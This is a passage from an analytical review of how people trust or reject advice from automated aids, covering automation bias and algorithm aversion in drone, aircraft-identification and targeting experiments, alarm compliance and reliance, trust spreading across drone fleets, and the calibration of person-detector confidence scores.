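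Someone who believes that her partner is the better judge should usually give way when they disagree, by the same Bayesian reasoning that applies to a detector. The students' mistake was believing that the robot was the better judge, and the experiment gave them little evidence to correct that belief. Holbrook and colleagues remark that participants might have concluded from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But a robot as accurate as the students, making independent errors, would have disagreed with them in about five of the 12 trials, and the guessing robot disagreed in six, a difference too small to notice. A student who felt that she was guessing would have expected even a perfect robot to disagree with her half the time.

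No participant in the drone task learned whether she or the robot had been right, and the robot never visibly made a mistake. This matters because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same mistake, as *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found. The drone results therefore show that people credit an unfamiliar machine with competence before they have any evidence of it, but not that they go on trusting a machine after it has proved unreliable.

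A more worrying explanation comes from a pessimistic view of decision aids described by the Australian Army Research Centre, in which soldiers who can blame a machine for a bad outcome have less reason to prevent one. The students who deferred while still in doubt would fit this view. But participants were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which suggests that they cared about the consequences and weren't just handing over the decision.

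### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Holbrook and colleagues tested people with no military training and recommended repeating the work with experts. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) partly did this in *What is Human in Judgment?*, comparing 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that two of the three researchers had run in 2022. In that survey, automation bias followed a pattern similar to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator more likely to follow bad advice.

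Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with immediate feedback, each participant judged five easier pictures and five harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Participants could always identify the aircraft in the easier pictures by comparing them with a guide, but in the harder ones something might completely hide a feature.

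After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions, while others read that it was still being tested and trained.

Kahn and colleagues report that in the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice (automation bias) 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. The cadets rejected right advice (algorithm aversion) in 44.4 per cent of these trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. At face value, algorithm aversion was about eleven times as common as automation bias among the cadets and five times as common among the public.

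But both figures depend on which trials the researchers counted. The percentages are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Each person had five easier trials, and AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so there should be about 524 and 1,560 trials with AI advice. The reported totals are close to these estimates, so they probably include every such trial, whether the advice was right or wrong and whether or not it contradicted the participant.

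The paper also gives a second, higher pair of figures for automation bias. The earlier pair includes the trials in which the advice was right, about half of the total, where nobody could follow wrong advice. The second analysis keeps only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. By this measure, the cadets followed wrong advice in 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent. Both figures are roughly double the earlier ones, which is what halving the number of trials would produce, so the adjustments probably changed little.

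The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Most of the rejections probably came from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it, which the researchers would have counted as rejection because nobody switched. They counted 229 rejections of right advice in the cadets' 516 trials. If the advice was right in about half of those trials, cadets rejected it about nine times out of ten, and it is hard to believe they did so when it contradicted them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The 44 and 45 per cent are therefore very weak evidence of how often people reject a machine that is right when they are wrong.

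The cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's credentials. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still under test, whereas the public switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the contrast is more informative than the exact rates. Whether the adviser was human or artificial made no significant difference to either group.

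Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Outside a laboratory, giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible. In this experiment, though, the tested and untested advisers were equally likely to be wrong, so the cadets were responding to how the advisers were described, not to a difference in their advice. An honest test report would help an operator with the same habit, but a report that covered only clear weather would mislead them.

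It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. They knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. Among the public, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7. Yet neither knowledge nor attitudes predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the paper gives little direct support to the idea that AI education made the difference. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than chance, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice from any source. The practice score didn't predict who would follow wrong advice either, but five pictures are too few to measure a person's skill well. The cadets also took the survey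 three years later than the public, for a small amount of course credit, and were mostly men.

### Soldiers who resist the machine

Overriding a machine can be as deadly as obeying it. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

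*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments that tested a close replica of a military AI targeting system on 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. Its abstract, in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. When the system included features that explained its recommendations, aversion fell and participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully.

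The study appears to come from a project led by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross and the cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was to give military personnel intelligence about a target, attribute it to either AI or human analysts, and see which they deferred to more. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a researcher who ran an experiment with Gross and Shandler argues that people often claim without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and overlook a reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

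The comparison with a human analyst strengthens this design. Anyone should demand more evidence before a strike that could kill bystanders, so a low approval rate alone would show only caution. If people are more cautious about AI than about an analyst who reports the same thing, the source of the report must matter to them. But that preference is an error only if the AI is at least as reliable as the analyst. An officer may also reasonably value being able to question an analyst about how he reached his conclusion and hold him responsible for it afterwards.

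People who become less averse to a machine's recommendations don't necessarily judge them better. Suppose that a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong (the figures are invented). Without explanations, an officer approves 60 per cent of each kind, or 48 right strikes and 12 wrong ones. With explanations, she approves 75 per cent of each, or 60 right strikes and 15 wrong ones. She is less averse, and she makes more correct decisions overall (65 instead of 56, counting the wrong strikes she rejects). But she is no better at telling good recommendations from bad, and three more strikes hit the wrong people. If the explanations had led her to approve 70 of the right strikes and 5 of the wrong ones, her approval rate would also have been 75 per cent, but her judgement would have improved a great deal.

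Approval rates, like agreement rates, don't distinguish correct approvals from mistaken ones, so researchers have to include some wrong recommendations and count how many people catch. More thoughtful evaluation is encouraging, but people can think hard about a bad recommendation and still approve it. The chat program that explained drone intrusion alerts made people more likely to accept wrong verdicts.

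### Why the results conflict

The same group of people can show both overtrust and aversion. By the estimate above, the students who gave up 53 per cent of their right answers to the guessing robot also kept 28 per cent of their wrong ones when it was right. The first error is overtrust and the second is aversion, so an experimenter who counted only one would miss the other.

The two experiments with known right answers can be compared more directly by how often wrong advice made people give up a correct answer. For Kahn and colleagues, this means assuming that participants' first answers were as accurate as their answers in the practice round. The rate is then about 35 per cent for the public (18.2 divided by their 52 per cent) and about 11 per cent for the cadets (8.3 divided by their 77 per cent).

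| Participants | Could they check the advice against the picture? | Right before advice | Correct answers given up after wrong advice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Holbrook and colleagues) | No | 72% | 53% |
| Adults online (Holbrook and colleagues) | No | 65% | 70% |
| Public under 26 (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes | 52% (in practice) | 35% |
| Cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes | 77% (in practice) | 11% |

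Much of the difference probably comes from the factor in the second column, whether participants could still see the evidence they needed. In the drone task, the picture stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted, but the symbol she needed vanished after 0.65 seconds, so she had only a fading memory to weigh against her partner's confident advice. In the easier aircraft trials, the wings and tail remained visible, so a participant who received wrong advice could discover the error by comparing them with the guide, if she had the time and made the effort.

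A drone operator is like the cadet with the guide if the drone is hovering over the shape and she can enlarge the view. She is more like the student trying to remember a symbol if a box flashed up on one of six small video feeds and the drone has since flown on. The experiments suggest that she is much more likely to accept a false detection in the second case, and that saving the frame for her to inspect would help.

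This comparison is not conclusive, because the two experiments differed in other ways. Holbrook and colleagues used a talkative robot that introduced itself at length and then agreed with the participant in a practice trial, whereas the aircraft task used a line or two of text. The subject matter, participants and time limits also differed. To isolate the effect of checking, a researcher would have to use the same task and adviser and vary only whether the evidence stayed on the screen.

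The studies also differed in the feedback they gave. The aircraft participants learned during practice how accurate they were themselves, which gave them some basis for deciding whether to stick with their own judgment, but they learned nothing about their adviser's record. The drone participants learned neither. Even people who get feedback don't always defer to an accurate machine. The students in Douer and Meyer's inspection task got feedback, yet they gave an accurate warning light too little weight when the task was hard.

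It is also unclear how much of this behaviour is specific to machines. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human partner, so their participants might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger. In the aircraft task, people switched almost as often for the human analyst as for the algorithm (6.1 against 6.5 per cent among the cadets, and 11.1 against 12.1 per cent among the public). The Israeli personnel did treat the two differently, but their decision was about killing people, while the aircraft participants were only identifying an aeroplane. Stakes alone can't explain the pattern, because the drone task was also about killing and its participants still deferred to the robot. Those participants were students and online volunteers who had no professional experience of such decisions and no reason to think they were good at making them.

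In both experiments with known answers, participants first answered on their own, and many still abandoned that answer. Requiring operators to answer first therefore does not protect them from bad advice, and many real systems don't let them do so anyway. The Australian Army Research Centre describes vision AI, a decision aid in growing military use, which detects and tracks objects on a screen and labels each as a building, vehicle or person if the object is in the system's library. An operator who sees a shape labelled "vehicle" from the start may never form an opinion that the label could contradict.

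The experiments also leave out missed detections, the more important problem in aerial search. Participants always had a picture to judge, and the adviser nearly always gave a definite opinion. Kahn and colleagues point out that they could measure only the errors people make by following wrong advice, not those they make when a system fails to alert them.

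## How do earlier errors change the way the next disagreement is read?

Participants in the experiments above had no record to judge their adviser by, but an operator who has used a detector for an hour has one. She remembers the rocks it marked as hikers, or the colleague in a grey jacket it missed, and these memories affect how she responds to the next box or to a feed with no boxes.

### Compliance and reliance

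Research on alarms distinguishes compliance from reliance. *Compliance* means acting when the system alerts, for example by leaving other work to look at a box. *Reliance*, in the narrow sense used here, means staying passive while the system is silent, for example by leaving a video feed unwatched because no box has appeared. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) credits the distinction to Joachim Meyer. The resulting hypothesis is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

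*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that an ideal operator's compliance would depend only on how often alerts are right, and her reliance only on how often silence is right. These rates can differ widely. In the earlier invented example, the working network is right in 32 per cent of its alerts and 99.4 per cent of its silences. An operator should doubt each of its alerts, but the many false ones give her no reason to doubt its silence.

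Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the hypothesis in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone along a route, searched for targets and watched for system failures, aided by an imperfect alarm. False alarms were associated with poorer detection of failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

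Wickens and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in a similar simulation. The pilots looked for small camouflaged targets in the camera image while monitoring gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms rated 60 per cent reliable. One of these alarms made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. Pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

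| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| System failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Viewing time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Viewing time spent on the camera image | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Camouflaged targets found, when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

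Busy pilots whose alarm tended to go off when nothing was wrong looked at the gauges almost as late as pilots with no alarm. Wickens and colleagues estimate that these pilots then spent another 7.5 seconds checking before they responded. They detected fewer than half as many failures as the pilots without an alarm, even though their alarm had sounded for nearly every failure. Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures responded at once when it sounded but kept checking the gauges while it was silent, and seem to have found fewer targets in the camera image as a result. The evidence for that last effect is weak because each group had only about ten pilots.

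The alarm monitored gauges, whereas a perception network processes the camera image. If the same pattern holds for perception networks, a detector that raises many false alarms will make an operator slower to open the next alert, and one that misses people will make her search the feeds by eye. Searching by eye may be the right response in smoke, but it takes time from her other work.

### False alarms can undermine both

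Later experiments found that the two effects were less separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Half of the trials contained a failure. Two imperfect alarms each made 32 errors over 80 trials, one giving only false alarms and the other only misses.

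Misses reduced only reliance. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alerts as quickly as those with a perfect alarm. Students whose alarm gave false alerts responded more slowly to true ones, and even before any alert had sounded, their joystick control was worse than that of students with no alarm. They were apparently checking the gauge even though their alarm never missed a failure.

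Students who looked at the gauge early may have been preparing for an alert they knew was coming, since the false-alarm-prone device sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but observe that looking early didn't make decisions any faster. They also suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses.

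Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether noticeability was the cause. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red light for "threat" or a green light for "no threat". Both lights were equally visible, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Varying the green light's accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent did not significantly affect compliance with the red one. But when the red light was right only 75 per cent of the time, participants did not rely on the green one, even though it was right 90 per cent of the time. They did rely on it when the red light was right 95 per cent of the time.

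Ignoring the green light hurt the students' performance. Their scores without any lights suggest that they would have been right only about 69 per cent of the time on their own. Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation, that people fear misses more than false alarms and so become cautious whenever their trust falls. The experiment penalised both errors equally, so this caution didn't help there. It would be easier to justify in a search, where a miss can lead to a death.

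### Collision warnings with errors of equal prominence

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 participants monitor simulated drone flights with a collision-avoidance aid. They made the aid's false alarms and misses equally noticeable. One of the researchers, Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, lists four conditions. In one, the aid was always right, and in the other three it was right 70 per cent of the time. One of the three imperfect aids was prone to false alarms, another was prone to misses, and the third was apparently not biased towards either.

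Trust fell by a similar amount whichever error the aid tended to make, and grew during the experiment only when the aid was perfect. But as the original hypothesis predicts, participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one. According to Yamani, lower trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not for their effect on reliance. A trust questionnaire might therefore help predict whether an operator will respond to an alert, but it is of little use for predicting whether she will watch the feed when there is no alert.

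Error rates of about 30 per cent, which Yamani describes as unrealistically high for future air transport, may be too low for person detectors. In the mountain searches by Gotovac and colleagues, about 93 per cent of the network's boxes were false. The invented network classifies 90 per cent of scenes correctly, yet 68 per cent of its alerts are wrong. The false-alarm-prone device in the joystick experiment was right in only 60 per cent of trials, but a smaller share of its alerts (44 per cent) was wrong. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't protect a search operator from the loss of compliance found in these experiments.

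Group averages also hide differences between people. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses data from a simulated surveillance task in which participants rated their trust after every trial with four drones whose threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) reports that Guo and Yang identified three patterns in how trust changes over repeated trials. Some people update their trust roughly according to Bayes' rule, some have trust that swings sharply up and down, and others have very low trust. Two operators who have seen the same six false alarms may therefore respond differently to the next box.

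### When one drone's failure lowers trust in the others

An operator of several drones must also decide how much one drone's error should affect trust in the others. The *pull-down effect* is a loss of trust in a system's reliable components because another component has failed. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, trace the finding to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice. They contrast this effect with component-specific trust, in which a person judges each device by its own record.

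Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* that Joseph Lyons and colleagues looked for the effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots. In a cockpit simulator, each pilot supervised four drones through six scenarios and ended each scenario by choosing a drone to strike a ground target. In four scenarios, one drone made an error. Mator and Piper's design for the study called for the drone to lag behind the formation and then correct itself, and for a controller to tell any pilot who hadn't reported the error within 20 seconds.

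The pilots' trust in the other three drones did not fall significantly. The pilots found the faulty drone more mentally demanding to supervise. Giving the drones different type names and capabilities made no detectable difference.

Lyons stresses that the sample was small and the result needs replication. A modest pull-down effect could have gone unnoticed among 13 pilots. The strike decision was also a poor test of general distrust, because the pilots had to choose one of the four drones even if they had lost some trust in all of them. The trust ratings are better evidence, since a pilot could give all four drones lower ratings.

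*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) found the opposite with a different task. Participants monitored two drones on their way to goal locations while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone had low reliability, participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable one less. The difference may be due to the pilots' experience or to the type of error. A pilot could see the other three drones holding formation, which was direct evidence that they didn't share the fault.

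Trusting the other drones less after one fails is reasonable if they probably share the cause of the failure. In an invented example, each drone has a 2 per cent chance of a fault of its own, such as a dirty lens, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a fault common to the fleet, such as snow that was missing from the network's training data. Before the flight, each drone has about a 4 per cent chance of being impaired. If the operator then learns that one drone is impaired but not why, the chance for each of the others rises to about 51 per cent. If she finds a dirty lens that fully explains the failure, it drops back to about 4 per cent.

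Drones that run the same network have the same learned weaknesses. If one of them misses a person lying in the snow, the others may well miss him too, and an operator who blamed that drone alone would trust the rest too much. An error caused by a mud-spattered camera, a loose mount or a failing radio link is no reason to doubt the other drones. A single false alarm from a network known to produce many is no reason either, because it doesn't indicate a new fault.

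She can separate these causes by sending a second drone over the same spot. If it detects the colleague from a similar height and angle, the first drone is probably at fault. If it also misses him, a shared cause becomes more likely, although he may just be hard to see. To interpret the result, she needs to know which drones share a network and a camera type, and she may not be able to work that out from names such as "SNAKE" and "LION" in the fighter-pilot study.

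### What experience of crewed flight may change

Operators also bring experience from outside drone work. In *Trustworthy UAV relationships* (2022), interviews with six drone operators suggested that past experience was an important influence on trust. *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 operators online at the University of Southampton and compared those who had at least 100 hours of crewed flight with those who had fewer. The two groups did not differ in general propensity to trust automation, but the group with more crewed experience rated drone systems as significantly less trustworthy.

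Flying experience may have taught these operators what can go wrong. However, the survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether anyone's trust changed or whether flying was the cause. Former pilots may also be older, fly different drones or work under stricter rules, any of which could explain their lower ratings. A lower rating is not evidence of better judgement unless it can be compared with how reliable the systems were. The survey asked about drone systems generally and recorded no decisions about detections, so it cannot show whether the more experienced group would reject more false detections or more correct ones.

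The small sample also limits what the similar propensity scores can show. Even if the 38 operators had split evenly into two groups of 19, the difference between the groups would have had to be large, about 0.9 standard deviations, for the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The survey could easily have missed a smaller difference.

### Learning without knowing who was right

The students in the joystick and digit tasks learned after every trial whether they were right, and the fighter pilots heard about any error they had overlooked. Drone operators often get no such feedback, and what they do learn depends on their own decisions.

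If an operator accepts a false detection and sends a team, the team finds a rock and she learns that the network was wrong. If she rejects a correct detection, nobody checks the spot and she may never learn of her mistake. The less she trusts the alerts, the fewer she follows up, so she has fewer chances to discover that some were right. Her distrust can then persist even if the network has improved since she formed it.

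The operator learns even less when the network reports nothing, because if they both miss a person, they appear to agree. People are rare in the invented example, so even a network that never reports anything would be right about 95 per cent of the scenes. It would have about a 36 per cent chance of making no errors over 20 separate scenes, so an operator could consider it excellent even if she learned the truth about each one.

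She therefore learns mostly about false alarms. The experiments suggest that this will slow her response to the next alert, while the misses that should make her search a feed with no alerts go unrecorded. In bad weather, detectors fail mainly by missing people, so she may learn little from experience about the errors that matter most.

A team can correct part of this by having a second person review rejected detections after the flight and report back to the operator. Checking a random sample of frames without boxes is less useful in a search for one lost hiker, because nearly all of those frames won't show the hiker whether or not the network works. The team can learn more about misses by flying over known targets, such as a colleague lying on the ground.

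## Does showing the network's confidence help?

An operator who seldom finds out whether past detections were right could still judge the next one if she knew how often similar detections are correct. The confidence score shown beside a detection often differs from that rate, though it looks like the same number. Even when the two match, people who see the score don't always make better decisions.

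### Where the score comes from

For each possible box, a detector uses the pixels to compute a raw value, z, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula, typically 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A raw value of 0 becomes 0.5, and 2.2 becomes 0.9. Training adjusts the network's weights so that boxes around labelled people score close to 1 and boxes around background close to 0.

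Training does not ensure that a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right. A network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still reduce the penalty that training minimises by pushing its scores towards 0 and 1, which makes it more confident but no more accurate on new images. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes such overconfidence as well known in modern networks.

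Confidence scores from different detectors aren't comparable. For each of its three detectors, *AegisBench* chose the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms on clear images. On one image set, the thresholds were 0.30, 0.60 and 0.96. A score of 0.5 would therefore count as a detection from the first detector and as background from the other two.

### Measuring the error

A network is *calibrated* if the share of correct detections at each score equals the score. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how far a network is from this. An engineer sorts test detections into bins of similar scores, finds the gap between accuracy and mean score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the detections:

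ECE = sum over all bins of (detections in the bin ÷ all detections) × |accuracy in the bin − mean score in the bin|

In an invented example, a detector raises 100 alerts in clear weather and 100 in snow, with the same scores both times.

| | Clear weather | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 60 alerts scored 0.9 | 45 (75%) | 24 (40%) |
| Correct among 40 alerts scored 0.6 | 24 (60%) | 10 (25%) |
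| ECE | 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09 | 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.44 |

In clear weather, the detector's confidence scores of 0.6 are accurate, but its scores of 0.9 are too high. In snow, an alert scored 0.9 is more likely to be wrong than right, but the operator sees the same score as in clear weather.

A detector can have a low ECE even if its scores aren't useful. If the detector had given all 100 clear-weather alerts a score of 0.69, its ECE would be zero, because 69 of them are correct, but the score would not help anyone pick out the 31 false ones. ECE also doesn't count the people a detector misses, since they have no box and no score.

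### What recalibration and ensembles can repair

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the image itself. If a person appears as a smudge a few pixels wide, more training won't settle what the smudge is, but a better picture might. *Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data* (2023) gives an example in which a possible victim's score rose from 0.195 to 0.90 after the drone flew closer. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, for example if a network has never processed pictures of people in snow, and can be reduced with more examples.

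Missing training data seems to explain part of the low-light failures in *AegisBench*, but darkening may also have removed some of the information the detectors needed. At the mildest level of darkening, one detector found 45 per cent of the people in a set of images where another found none, so those images still contained usable information. After extra training on moderately darkened images, the three detectors found between 6 and 19 per cent of the people in the darkest images, where they had previously found none. The improvement hardly carried over to real darkness. In 300 night images, the detector that had gained most found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before.

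An operator can't tell from a single confidence score whether the uncertainty calls for a closer look or for less trust in the network.

*Recalibration* adjusts the scores after training. In *temperature scaling*, an engineer divides every raw value by a constant T, chosen to fit a set of labelled images. In the invented example, T = 2 would turn 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.55, reducing the clear-weather ECE from 0.09 to 0.02. *Isotonic regression* maps scores to the accuracy observed at each level and never moves a higher score below a lower one. Nizri and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a rain-forecasting network from 0.089 to 0.008.

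Neither method reverses the ranking of two alerts by confidence, so neither makes a network better at telling a hiker from a rock. Recalibration can also change what a drone does if nobody adjusts its thresholds. With T = 2, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67, and a drone set to stop and wait for the operator at 0.70 would no longer stop.

Recalibration also depends on the images used to fit it. If the engineer chose T = 2 for clear weather, alerts in snow that used to score 0.9 would score 0.75, but only 40 per cent of them are correct. The ECE in snow would fall only from 0.44 to 0.33. A better correction would need labelled images from snow, which a team is unlikely to have if it didn't expect snow.

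An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Engineers average their scores and treat a wide spread as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If five networks all give a shape a score of 0.6 and another five give it 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, both groups have the same average, but the second group's disagreement suggests that the training images weren't enough to determine what the shape was.

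Disagreement between networks is a useful sign of uncertainty only if unfamiliar images make them disagree. When *AegisBench* trained one of its detectors three times with different random seeds, all three versions found nobody in the darkest images.

### Measurements on aerial detectors

Calibration errors are often modest when the test images resemble the training images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) tested a person detector on thermal images from drones, using a version of ECE that also accounts for box placement. The error was between 0.065 and 0.069, depending on how strongly people stood out from their surroundings.

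A standard training method for improving calibration made it worse, with errors of 0.068 to 0.076. The method penalises high scores on wrong detections, and it counts a detection as right only if its box overlaps the true one enough. Overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual minimum is 0.5. For a person only 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap of 0.30, so training lowers the score of a detection that any operator would accept. Calibration improved when Zhang and Su replaced overlap with a measure based on distance. A published calibration error is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which detections were counted as correct.

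A single average can also hide which scores are poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) tested detectors that spot drones, not detectors mounted on them. Its thermal detector was well calibrated at scores above about 0.95 but overconfident around 0.55. On a search drone with two thresholds, middling scores trigger a second scan. Recalibration doesn't always help either. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), temperature scaling raised the ECE of another drone-spotting detector from 0.051 to 0.058. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because rescaling also changed which detections passed the minimum score for the analysis.

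Conditions outside the training data can cause much larger errors in confidence scores. When one *AegisBench* detector scored a box at 0.96 or higher, the box was right 97 per cent of the time in clear images, but only 51 per cent of the time in the simulated sun glint that multiplied the detector's false alarms. In glint, the scores therefore overstated the detector's accuracy by about 45 percentage points or more. The glint was artificial, but an operator flying over water at midday has no reason to assume that real glare would cause smaller errors.

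Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI* that recalibration cut a search-and-rescue system's calibration error from 0.93 to 0.14. This result deserves little weight because they didn't check the detections against what the pictures showed. Their labels came from file names, and for most real images the label depended on the remainder when the timestamp was divided by five. They acknowledge that the method needs validation against expert labels. Without that validation, the figures don't show how often the system was right.

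### A calibrated label that did not improve decisions

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether stating confidence helps people when the stated confidence is accurate, as it would be if the calibration problem were solved. Each of 131 students planned 200 missions for uncrewed air, ground and surface vehicles. For each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and factors such as rain. An automated aid recommended one of the two and was right 75 per cent of the time. After every mission, the students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

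For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and the recommendations were right at exactly those rates, so the ECE was zero. The other 64 students saw no label. Every student did half the missions with a more transparent display that also showed how the aid had calculated its result and which factors it had included.

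| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Less transparent display | 86% | 72% |
| More transparent display | 91% | 73% |
| No confidence label | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence label | 89% | 72% |
| When the label was "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| When the label was "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

Transparency helped people accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, for which 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The effect was 0.34 on accepting right advice and 0.16 on *sensitivity*, or how well people tell right advice from wrong. Transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the aid in general (0.18).

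The confidence label had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But when the aid was only somewhat confident, students were less inclined to agree with it and took about 12 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with about 10 when it was highly confident. Their sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two labels, so there is no clear evidence that the label helped them find the aid's mistakes.

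Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that there was no overall effect because the two labels were equally common, so greater agreement under one cancelled out greater scepticism under the other. They had also expected the "somewhat confident" label to make people study the transparent display more closely and benefit more from it, but found no sign of this.

The students may also have had little to gain from the labels. Under a standard model of such decisions, an ideal decision-maker with the students' sensitivity would choose correctly in about 87 per cent of missions if she knew only that the aid was right 75 per cent of the time, and in about 89 per cent if she also had the labels. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement that small, even if the students had used the labels perfectly.

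### Pilots with a more revealing score

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found that showing a neural network's confidence clearly helped pilots. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

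Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the different result to how well the confidence level predicted whether the advice was right. The icing aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was therefore usually the right choice, and some pilots reported doing this. In the vehicle task, the same strategy would have meant rejecting correct advice in 60 per cent of the "somewhat confident" cases. Even in the simulator, pilots who used this strategy rejected the quarter of low-confidence advice that was right.

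The pilots also had to fly an aircraft, which presumably left them less time to check the advice, while the students had no other task. Tatasciore and colleagues note that participants also had a second task in earlier studies where graded alarms helped. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but a drone operator watching several feeds is closer to the pilots in this respect.

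### When the person is unsure about the same cases

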